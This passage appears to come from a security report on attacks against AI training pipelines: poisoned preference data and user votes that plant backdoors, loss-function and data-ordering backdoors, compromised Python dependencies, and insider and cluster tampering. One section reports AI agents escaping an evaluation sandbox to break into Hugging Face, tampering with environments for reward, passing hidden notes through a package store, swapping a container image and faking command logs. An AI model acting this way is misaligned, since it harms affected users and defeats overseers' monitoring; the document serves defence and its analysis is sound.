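Scattered swaps still do little, because honest workers' choices outnumber them. If attackers swap a share *p* of otherwise similar comparisons, the reward gap between safe and harmful answers settles at log((1 − p) / p). With 5 percent swapped, the safe answer scores 2.9 points higher. Attackers can avoid being outnumbered by swapping only comparisons whose prompts contain a trigger. The reward model can then fit everyone's choices by favouring harmful answers after the trigger and safe ones otherwise.

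*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether poisoned feedback could plant a backdoor in a reward model, using about 42,500 public comparisons from Anthropic. Poisoning 212 of them (0.5 percent) cut the model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3 to 42.5 percent, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on other prompts didn't fall.

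Corrupting the finished language model took about ten times as much poison, roughly 5 percent of the comparisons. In this second step, the language model writes its own answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's answers *y* to prompts *x*. The second penalises the model π for moving away from its starting point π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The attacker can't write the answers or score them directly. A high score for harmful text has an effect only if the model happens to produce such text after a prompt with the trigger, so with only a few poisoned prompts, training has few harmful answers to reinforce.

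An attack restricted to prompts about murder worked at a poisoning rate of 3 percent. Two passes through a general dataset with the same poisoning rate also produced a working backdoor, but it was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5 percent, even though the model had processed more poisoned prompts in total. The finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters may therefore not apply to this kind of training.

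Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Attack success against DPO varies widely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 100 percent success on a model with 1.7 billion weights by swapping 2 percent of the pairs. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a 10 percent poisoning rate gave success rates of only 30 and 7 percent on two models, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in over 98 percent of the poisoned pairs. A possible explanation given in the paper is that DPO optimises a relative preference, which training can satisfy by making the rejected answer much less likely while the model still almost never writes the attacker's answer.

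### Weak attacks at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues also tested the effect of poisoning both the instruction data and the preference data with the same trigger. Their instruction set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals made the model comply with over 90 percent of harmful requests containing the trigger. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to nearly zero, but the backdoor returned if the preference data was also poisoned.

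| Later training | Poisoned refusals | Poisoned comparisons | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 percent | None | Success near zero |
| PPO | None | 5 percent | No meaningful success |
| PPO | 2 percent | 5 percent | The backdoor works |
| DPO | 0.5 percent | None | Success near zero |
| DPO | None | 2 percent | 100 percent success |
| DPO | 0.5 percent | 1 percent | Nearly 100 percent success |

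The second row suggests that Rando and Tramèr's figure of 5 percent may be too low for an attacker who can poison only the comparisons. For simplicity, they also put their poisoned examples into the earlier supervised stage, though they write that the attack works without this.

Clean training doesn't always suppress an instruction backdoor. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. The difference may be that Sanderson and colleagues' clean comparisons directly contradicted the planted behaviour, as with poison planted in pretraining.

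### Votes from users

Developers also train models on feedback from ordinary users, who can rate answers but can't write them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "love" reactions to Meta's chatbot. Users gave one to only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the developers raised the share of such messages in the training data to 10 percent. This makes the signal usable, but it also gives a person who reacts often, for whatever reason, about a hundred times the weight they would otherwise have. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, limit the reactions' influence on the chatbot.

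In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only chat with a model and vote on its responses. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. The researchers simulated this feedback and mixed 200 poisoned records with 1,800 ordinary ones. A 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5 percent of two-option questions before training on this mix and in 51 percent afterwards. The share rose to 65 percent if the attacker had also included the target question in the prompt.

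Guessing would give 50 percent, so the lower figure may mean only that the model had become unsure. On open questions, which are a stricter test, the invented animal and false financial news had no effect in sets of up to 5,000 records, even when 40 percent of the records were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote. With the original 200 records, 60 percent of the model's solutions to open coding tasks switched off a check on the server's identity. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to teach it a new fact.

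Diluting the poison with clean data again helped little. In two-option questions about financial news, a model trained on 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones gave the false answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without poison. The main experiments used KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11 percent of two-option questions and 5 percent of open answers. The effect on two-option questions was far smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

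### Extracting other contributors' data

A contributor can also poison the training data to steal other people's contributions. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public. The attacker submits ordinary examples along with some in which a user asks for a question on a topic and the assistant supplies one. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions resembling its training data, including data other people submitted. After the model is released, the attacker asks it for questions on hundreds of topics and collects the output.

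On one model, adding 50 planted examples to 5,040 genuine ones raised the number of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from about 120 (2.38 percent) to about 445 (8.84 percent). On a different dataset, with 100 planted examples, the share rose from 1.21 to 5.53 percent on one model but only from 1.19 to 1.28 percent on another. The questions were public mathematics and coding problems, so the experiment shows that contributions can leak but doesn't measure how much personal information would leak.

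The planted examples contain nothing false or offensive, which makes them hard to filter. Furukawa and Oprea tried ten filter settings, and five flagged none of the planted examples. They write that "most" settings flagged none, but their table shows half. The best setting flagged 39 percent of the planted examples, but 63 percent of everything it flagged was harmless. All ten settings used only the text of the examples, not who had submitted them.

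Calculating the training loss on answers but not questions reduced word-for-word leakage, but poisoning still increased leakage in most cases. The attack used about 40,000 responses from the model, so limiting queries would slow it down.

### Measured defences

Wan and colleagues measured three ways to weaken their 100-example attack on the model with 3 billion weights.

| Defence | Negative texts with the trigger classified as positive | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
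|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 percent | None |
| Remove the 6.3 percent of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Stop after two passes through the data instead of ten | 21.4 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Use a learning rate ten times lower | 29.9 percent | 8.0 percent |

The first defense, removing high-loss examples, works because strong poison contradicts the model's predictions and so has a high loss. But the developer has to measure the loss early. After six passes through the training data, the model had learned much of the poison, and removing half of it would have meant discarding 53.2 percent of the data. The developer also gives up accuracy without knowing whether there was an attack.

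Limiting each contributor's control also seems to help. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, recovery on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 8.44 to 3.49 percent when the attacker could write only the prompts and a hosted model wrote the responses. Hillel and colleagues' model gave the false claim in 93 percent of open answers when the attacker could write training records directly, but not when the attacker could only vote on a similar number of answers.

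Rando and Tramèr suggest a version of this for preference data, in which one worker writes the prompt and another ranks the answers. They didn't test it, but the arithmetic suggests it would help. If hostile workers make up a share *f* of the workforce and the developer pairs people at random, they control both the prompt and the ranking in only *f*² of the comparisons. To control both in 5 percent of comparisons, they would need to make up about 22 percent of the workforce. Honest rankers would also see many of the prompts with the trigger and choose the safe answer, which would teach the reward model to ignore the trigger.

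Training methods that tolerate bad records are less mature. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) applies mathematical guarantees against poisoning to a reward model, but the model only computes a weighted sum of text features. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes forms of DPO that withstand a limited number of deliberately swapped preference labels, and notes that earlier work on fixed datasets focused mostly on random errors. Correct labels can outweigh random errors more easily because random errors don't cluster around a trigger.

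### Contributor limits, delays, comparisons and rollback

None of these experiments measured four controls that a developer might reasonably try first. Their value depends on the attack.

A limit on how many records each account can contribute raises the attacker's costs. If the attack needs *n* records in the training set, each account can submit *c*, and the developer trains on a random share *q* of submissions, the attacker needs about

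n / (c × q)

accounts. For 100 votes, with a limit of five per account and one vote in ten used for training, that is 200 accounts. The limit protects little if new accounts are free and the developer doesn't look for groups that behave alike.

Holding back new feedback for a few weeks gives the developer time to find such groups. A delay alone helps less than it would for Wikipedia, where editors correct bad edits in the meantime. Nobody corrects other people's votes, so someone has to examine the feedback during the delay, for example by looking for many new accounts that upvote the same unusual claim.

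When fine-tuning takes little compute, developers can check a data source by training another model without it and comparing the two. This can reveal a change that affects ordinary answers, such as more insecure code, but it will miss a backdoor unless the test includes the trigger. The result also depends on whether sources are added or removed, and how many at a time. In the PPO experiment, the backdoor required both poisoned sources, so a developer who added one suspect source at a time to clean data would have found nothing wrong with either. Removing one at a time from the full mix would have made the backdoor disappear each time, showing that both were involved. If either source were enough on its own, the developer would have to remove both together to see a change.

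Rollback means returning to an earlier model while the developer retrains without the bad records. It requires saved weights and a list of which records went into each version. A developer who trains on user votes should also check the feedback collected since the attack, because users were rating answers from a poisoned model. Rollback can't recover contributors' data that an attacker has already extracted.

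## Training code and software dependencies

Malicious training software can backdoor a model even if the developer has vetted every record in the dataset. Training code usually relies on many open-source packages, which Python's installer, pip, downloads from a public index called PyPI. Those packages depend on others, so developers often run code from projects they have never heard of.

A package normally runs with the same permissions as the training job that uses it. Malicious code in a package can read the job's credentials, such as access keys for cloud storage, and send them to an attacker, or use the job's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It can also copy the training data or the weights, though a model with 32 billion weights fills 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a transfer that large may attract attention. A storage key is a short string, so it is easier to send unnoticed,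 and the attacker can use it to download the weights later. Malicious code can also alter the training itself by changing the loss, the saved checkpoints, or the examples as they are loaded.

### A backdoor in the loss function

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that calculates the loss. Their attacker can't modify the training data, watch the code run or see the finished model.

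At each training step, the altered code copies some of the genuine examples in memory, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's labels. It then returns a weighted sum of two losses, much like the one a hostile model supplier minimises:

L = α L_main(θ; x, y) + (1 − α) L_backdoor(θ; x*, y*)

Here θ again stands for the weights, *x* and *y* are the genuine examples and labels, and *x\** and *y\** are the altered copies. The supplier can try several balances between the two terms and keep the best. The blind attacker never sees a result, so the code has to find, during training, a balance that keeps accuracy high on both tasks.

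Checking the stored dataset does not reveal the attack, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory. In one experiment the trigger was a single pixel. Other backdoors needed no change to the input, so an ordinary user could trigger one by accident. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that the attack could evade every defence known at the time, and they proposed new defences.

A reviewer could easily overlook the extra loss term. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that three of the most popular PyTorch projects (fairseq, transformers and fastai) contain multiple loss computations. A developer might notice that training steps take longer because of the extra examples, or could calculate the loss on a fixed batch with independently written code and compare the results. An attacker could defeat both checks by keeping the malicious code inactive during short tests.

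### An impostor package in PyTorch's nightly builds

In December 2022, PyTorch's daily test versions, called nightly builds, depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip gave the PyPI package precedence. This type of attack, called dependency confusion, didn't require the uploader to break into anything.

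PyTorch (2022) told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it, because the installation included a malicious program. The program ran only when other code imported triton, which PyTorch didn't do by default. According to Wiz (2022), it collected system information and files and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries. A firewall that blocks other traffic may let such queries through because computers use DNS to look up the addresses of websites.

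PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. According to AVID (2023), its first response included renaming and removing the dependency. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but affected users had no obvious way to verify this.

### Ultralytics and the infected replacement

In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious releases of Ultralytics, a package for training and running image recognition models. The attacker entered through GitHub Actions, which builds and publishes software automatically. For the first two releases, the attacker poisoned the cache of files that one build leaves for the next, as Gooding (2024) explains in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*. The official build process then packaged the malicious code.

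The infected Ultralytics version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI on the evening of 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42, also infected, appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for an hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, and the first stayed up for about eight hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The attacker could do this because the project had not replaced a compromised API token, a credential that lets its holder publish releases.

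Users discovered the attack on the Ultralytics Python package. Some reported that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another saw processor use jump to 100 percent, according to Gooding (2024) in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*. The payload was XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) write in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that there may be a substantial number of victims, but they give no count.

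### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attackers behind the compromise that affected Mercor gained access to publish through Trivy, a security tool that scans for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy and also held the credentials for publishing on PyPI. On 19 March, the hacking group TeamPCP used a stolen token to put malicious code behind nearly every version label of Trivy's GitHub Action (Akamai, 2026).

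On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Both searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. The malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that many companies use to run their software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

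LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but it advises anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 UTC to check their system. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) relays a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Automated builds can download a package repeatedly, so this isn't a count of victims. A blog by lilMONSTER (2026) gives much higher figures, which it attributes to PyPI. It says two and a half hours passed before quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx.

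The malware was discovered partly by luck. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch investigated after LiteLLM, which a plugin had installed as a dependency, crashed inside the code editor Cursor. A bug in the malware had kept starting copies of a process until the machine ran out of memory. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) argues that the malware would have run silently without the bug.

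The theft reached well beyond Mercor. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

### LiteLLM again, and other compromises in 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

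The LiteLLM attack began with a key that someone had accidentally put in a public repository in May. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October an attacker used it to reach an internal system and extract a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation, then stole tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM had normally required an account locked to a particular device to approve releases, but earlier that week it had begun letting any two engineers trigger and approve them. The attacker used one engineer's token to trigger the release and the other's to approve it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which draws on the project's final analysis. In its first account, published during the investigation, LiteLLM had suspected a software vulnerability.

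The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. This time the malware also infected the public Docker images, which bundle LiteLLM with the software it needs. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security firms spotted the malware within six minutes of publication. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models the keys gave access to.

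PyTorch Lightning is closer to the training process because developers use it to run the training loop. On 30 April 2026, attackers who had compromised its publisher account released malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) says the code collected developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. The malicious code ran when a program imported Lightning. The security company Socket detected the attack shortly after the versions were published. The project was still investigating how the attackers had got in when VPN Central's *Popular Python package lightning hacked in supply chain attack* (2026) appeared.

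A project can avoid some attacks by having fewer dependencies. On 11 May, researchers found a malicious release of mistralai, the package for calling Mistral's models. The release was part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM wasn't affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package (LiteLLM, 2026).

### The demonstration against PyTorch

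An attacker who could publish altered releases of PyTorch would reach far more training jobs than one who compromised Lightning. In 2023, John Stawinski and another researcher found a possible way to publish such releases through PyTorch's runners, the machines that build and test proposed changes to the code.

The attackers began by submitting a typo fix to PyTorch. Once PyTorch accepted it, GitHub treated them as contributors, so their later proposals could run on PyTorch's machines without anyone's approval. Willison (2024), in *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, writes that they stole credentials from some of those machines. Stawinski's account, excerpted by PyCoder's Weekly, lists the secrets that PyTorch's build scripts used, including an Amazon key for uploading files and several GitHub tokens.

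The researchers reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 and published their work in January 2024. Meta said it had fixed the problem and paid them $5,000, according to SecurityWeek. The recommended remedies were to require approval for every outside contributor's code and to use isolated runners that each exist for only one job. The researchers demonstrated that a small configuration error put one of the field's central libraries at risk, but they didn't publish a malicious release.

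### Whether a dependency has changed a model's behaviour

There appears to be no public case of an attacker using a compromised dependency to change what a model learned. The malicious releases described here stole information or computing power, and the loss-function backdoor comes from research. Even the Lightning attackers, whose code ran inside software that controls training, targeted credentials.

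Profit probably explains much of this. A thief can use or sell a cloud key within hours, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the attacker knows what the victim is training and can later reach the finished model.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. People noticed the compromised Ultralytics release because of its heavy processor use, and the compromised March release of LiteLLM because it crashed. A changed loss function may be harder to notice, since it doesn't need to contact a server or use much extra memory. Credential theft can also be the first step in altering a model, if the stolen key can overwrite training data or checkpoints.

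### Which controls would have stopped each attack

Developers who use packages can pin them by listing the exact versions to install and a hash of each file. They can also wait before adopting new releases. Maintainers, who publish the packages, can isolate their builds from untrusted code and use publishing credentials that expire within minutes. The table assumes that the developer recorded the hashes before the attack.

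| Compromise | Pinned hashes | Waiting one day | Isolated builds | Short-lived publishing credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Yes | No, but a week would have | No | No |
| Ultralytics, first two releases | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Ultralytics, last two releases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| PyTorch Lightning | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
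| LiteLLM, October | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions has the best record, and the malicious releases of LiteLLM in March were a natural test of it. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies. But 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not pinned it in a way that would have excluded those releases.

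A version number alone gives less protection than a hash. The Trivy attackers changed what existing version labels pointed to, so a project that specified a label could still have received malicious code. PyPI used to let maintainers add files to old releases, so a project that specified a version could also have received a malicious file added later. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026).

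Pins eventually need updating, and a developer who updates during an attack records the hash of the malicious file. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release makes this less likely. Security companies scan releases as they appear, so they may find the malicious file in that time even if no user has reported harm. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes. Exempting those fixes from the wait is risky, because the version that replaced the infected Ultralytics 8.3.41 was also infected.

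The maintainers' controls are more specific to the route of attack. Isolation would probably have kept Trivy away from LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March, and expiring credentials would have made a token stolen earlier useless. Neither helped in October, when the attacker had enough access to make the official process publish the malicious version. Revoking the leaked key in May would have closed that route. PyTorch could have registered the name torchtriton on PyPI before anyone else did.

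Users can apply isolation and short-lived credentials to their own training jobs too. A job that can connect only to the storage it needs is harder to steal from, provided the restrictions cover DNS. A cloud key that expired after an hour would have been useless to the October attacker, who took more than four hours to test the stolen key. But malware that kept running could still have stolen a new one.

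None of these controls would reliably stop a quiet change to the loss function. Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody finds the problem in time, and pinning a version doesn't help if that version is already malicious. Comparing a package with its public source code would help if the attacker had altered only the package, and it would have flagged the first malicious Ultralytics release and both LiteLLM attacks. If the malicious change is also in the source, someone has to read the code to find it. Most developers can't realistically review every dependency, but they could review changes to the few that load data, calculate the loss, update the weights or save checkpoints, and keep those versions fixed for the whole training run.

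## Clusters, data stores and checkpoints

Training often takes weeks, and during that time even clean packages and vetted data sit on shared machines. Anyone who can write to those machines can change the model without getting past a curation filter, a reviewer or a package scanner. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who already has access to a system will often find it more practical to attack its AI components directly than to use the mathematical methods that most research focuses on.

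### What someone with write access can change

An insider can edit records after the developer has approved them and before the training job reads them. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor would take up about 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token, while a dataset like Olmo 3's takes up about 22 terabytes, so nobody would notice the change from the file sizes.

A configuration file sets the learning rate, the length of the run and the mixture weights. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example in which 80 percent of the training comes from high-confidence sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums. If a source supplies a share *w* of the training and a share *p* of its text is poisoned, that poison makes up *w* × *p* of the text the model trains on. Raising the forums' share from 5 to 20 percent therefore quadruples the model's exposure to planted forum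 posts. An attacker could also waste a whole run by setting a bad learning rate, which would look like an honest mistake.

Checkpoints let a job resume after a hardware failure, and each stage of training starts from the last checkpoint of the stage before. According to the coalition, different teams typically handle the stages and keep the model in separate storage between stages. Someone who can write to that storage can fine-tune a copy of the model on bad examples and put it back under the same name. Attackers can sometimes tamper with a model without retraining it. Smith and Ingram cite work by Zehavi and colleagues (2023), who made face recognition systems err on chosen people by editing the weights directly.

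A checkpoint may also record the training job's position in the data, so a small edit to that record can make the job skip or repeat a section. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor does best to swap the checkpoint after the final tests, when no further training will weaken the backdoor and nobody plans to test the model again.

### Changing only the order of the data

Training software shuffles the data and feeds it to the model in batches. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that someone who controls the shuffling can damage a model or plant a backdoor in it without changing any record.

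Order matters because each batch adjusts weights that earlier batches have already moved. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each batch moves it a fraction η of the way towards that batch's target. One batch has a target of 10 and the other a target of 0. With η = 0.5, the weight ends at 2.5 if the model sees the 10 first and at 5 if it sees the 10 last. With η = 0.01, it ends at 0.099 or 0.1. In general, for two batches A and B and small steps,

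θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where *g* is a batch's gradient and *H* records how that gradient changes as the weights change. The difference for one pair is tiny at a normal learning rate, but an attacker can arrange many batches so that the differences add up instead of cancelling.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker looks for genuine examples whose combined gradient resembles the gradient of an example with the trigger, and puts them in the same batch. The attacker can choose these examples using a second model trained on the same data, without seeing the target model's weights. Some versions of the attack also repeat certain examples and leave others out, which would be visible in a log of the records in each batch.

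The experiments used image classifiers trained on small photographs and a classifier of news articles. A single pass through maliciously ordered data could slow learning or undo earlier progress. In *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) found that changing the data order in one pass could shift a model's accuracy for particular groups with little effect on its overall accuracy.

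No one appears to have published a demonstration of a data-ordering attack on the pretraining of a large language model. Such an attack would probably be harder than those in published experiments, because one batch can contain millions of tokens, and the average gradient of so many documents is difficult to steer. Searching trillions of tokens for suitable documents would also take a lot of computing power. Small fine-tuning jobs that go through the data several times are closer to the published experiments. An insider who can also plant documents could use ordering more simply, by putting them near the end of the run so that fewer clean documents follow to weaken the backdoor.

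### Exposed clusters and a link with too many permissions

Ray is an open-source program that spreads machine learning jobs over many machines. Its developer, Anyscale, designed it for use inside a trusted network, so the interface for submitting jobs did not require a login. Many users left that interface open to the internet. In *ShadowRay* (2024), the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over such clusters for about seven months. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and could reach passwords, cloud credentials and models. Anyscale disputes that the missing login is a vulnerability, since its instructions told users not to expose Ray. Oligo argues that many security scans didn't flag the problem because of this dispute.

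Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) describes a larger successor to the campaign, in which hijacked clusters searched for other clusters to infect. It counts over 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the earlier report. These servers were exposed but not necessarily compromised. Oligo warned that someone who can submit jobs to a training cluster can also alter the models on it, but the harm it documented was theft and stolen computing time.

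Microsoft AI researchers published image models and told users to download them from a web address that included an access token. The token should have allowed people only to read those files, but it gave full control of the whole storage account, including permission to overwrite and delete. The security company Wiz, which found the problem in June 2023, reported that the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. A version of the token had been public since 2020, and the latest one was valid until 2051.

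Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it, and said that no customer data had been exposed. The write permission was a greater danger to other people's pipelines than the leaked messages, though public discussion focused on the messages. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that ran malicious code on the machines of people who followed the download instructions. Neither company reported that anyone had done so.

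### The accused intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The former intern reportedly denied responsibility.

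ByteDance has not published a technical account, so outsiders can't tell which files changed or how the company detected the disruption. Online descriptions of the method come from anonymous posts. The case is still useful for a threat model because the alleged attacker had legitimate access and, by ByteDance's account, disrupted training. An analyst who considered only hidden backdoors would miss an insider who wants colleagues' experiments to fail.

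### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

Sites that host models and datasets, such as Hugging Face, are data stores shared by many developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI, agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 agents took part.

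The agents ran code on 41 servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine, and took production credentials. They downloaded four private code repositories and read data from private datasets. Before the break-in, one agent had found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access.

The agents published a dataset of their own on Hugging Face and copied private data into public dataset repositories there. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and proposed merging the change, but OpenAI says nobody merged or released it.

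Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had verified its container images and published packages as clean. For public models, datasets and Spaces (apps that users host on the site), the company said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. This is a weaker assurance, and the disclosure doesn't state whether anyone compared the hosted files with earlier copies. In a later technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face said the only customer assets accessed were benchmark solutions stored in five datasets.

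The agents' goals may explain why there is no sign that they altered public models. OpenAI says they wanted solutions to the benchmark, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Neither goal required changing models. An intruder who wanted to poison models might have used the same access to do so, so the lack of any sign of tampering is poor evidence that the hosted files were safe. Users who had recorded hashes of their files before July could check for themselves whether those files had changed.

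### Automated agents as accounts

Developers increasingly let agents write training code, prepare data and launch jobs. These agents need credentials, and anyone who can influence an agent could use the access its credentials allow. An outsider might do this through text that the agent reads. An agent can also cause damage without an attacker, by making a mistake or by completing its task in an unintended way. A threat model should therefore list each agent as an account and record what it can read, change and start, and who can shut it off.

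OpenAI's account shows how an agent's write access can affect training. In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them. The research model behind most of the July attack was trained during this period. In other training tasks, agents earned rewards after tampering with their environment. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden software library but found a way to reach the original and copied it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model.

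Agents can also corrupt shared resources that other jobs use. On 9 July, one evaluation job replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's package store with its own. Any later job that requested the image could have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did, but the attempt resembles what a hostile insider might do to a training cluster.

Logs need protection from agents too. METR found that agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These findings may differ because METR and OpenAI examined different records. Either way, the authoritative log should be stored where the agent can't write to it.

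SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving machine accounts as few permissions as possible, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for unusual activity. Giving each agent its own credentials would also help, because shared credentials make it hard to tell which agent did what. Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

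### Storage locks, approvals and hashes

The controls in the table cover different changes. Replay means repeating part of the training from a saved checkpoint and comparing the results.

| Change | Write-once storage | Two-person approval | Hash check before use | Replay of a segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved records edited | Prevents it | No effect | Detects it | Detects it if the replay uses a clean copy |
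| Batches reordered | No effect | No effect | No effect on stored records | Detects it if the order was fixed beforehand |
| Mixture weights or learning rate changed | Protects the approved file only | Stops one person acting alone | Detects a changed file | Detects it |
| Checkpoint swapped | Prevents overwriting | No effect | Detects it | Detects it only in a segment that uses that checkpoint |

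Write-once storage refuses to overwrite or delete a file until a set date. It suits approved data because training only needs to read it. An insider can still point the job at a different copy, so the approved configuration should list the expected hashes and the training software should check them as it loads the data. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor core could hash Olmo 3's 22 terabytes of data in about six hours. Checkpoints take more space. If each weight takes 12 bytes, including the optimizer's state, a thousand full checkpoints of a model with 32 billion weights would fill about 400 terabytes, so a developer might lock only some of them.

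The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them before the next stage. Even an unsigned hash will reveal a swapped checkpoint if the developer records the hash immediately after saving, in a log the training job can add to but not edit. The hash doesn't show that the checkpoint was good when the job saved it. The developer also has to know where all the copies are. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the research model's family of weights by 23 July, but it found and shut down another checkpoint on 29 July.

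Two-person approval works best for rare, important changes, such as a new data mixture or the release of a model. The approvals have to come from two people, not just two credentials. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker approved a release with tokens stolen from two engineers. An engineer approving code written by their own agent also counts as only one person.

Separating duties limits what any one account can do. The people who run training don't need permission to change approved data, and those who approve data don't need permission to replace checkpoints. Download links need only read permission, and a read-only link would have prevented the most dangerous part of Microsoft's exposure. Small research teams often give everyone full access for convenience. Even when duties are separated, cluster administrators may be able to bypass the restrictions, so someone else should review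 their logs.

### Repeating part of the training

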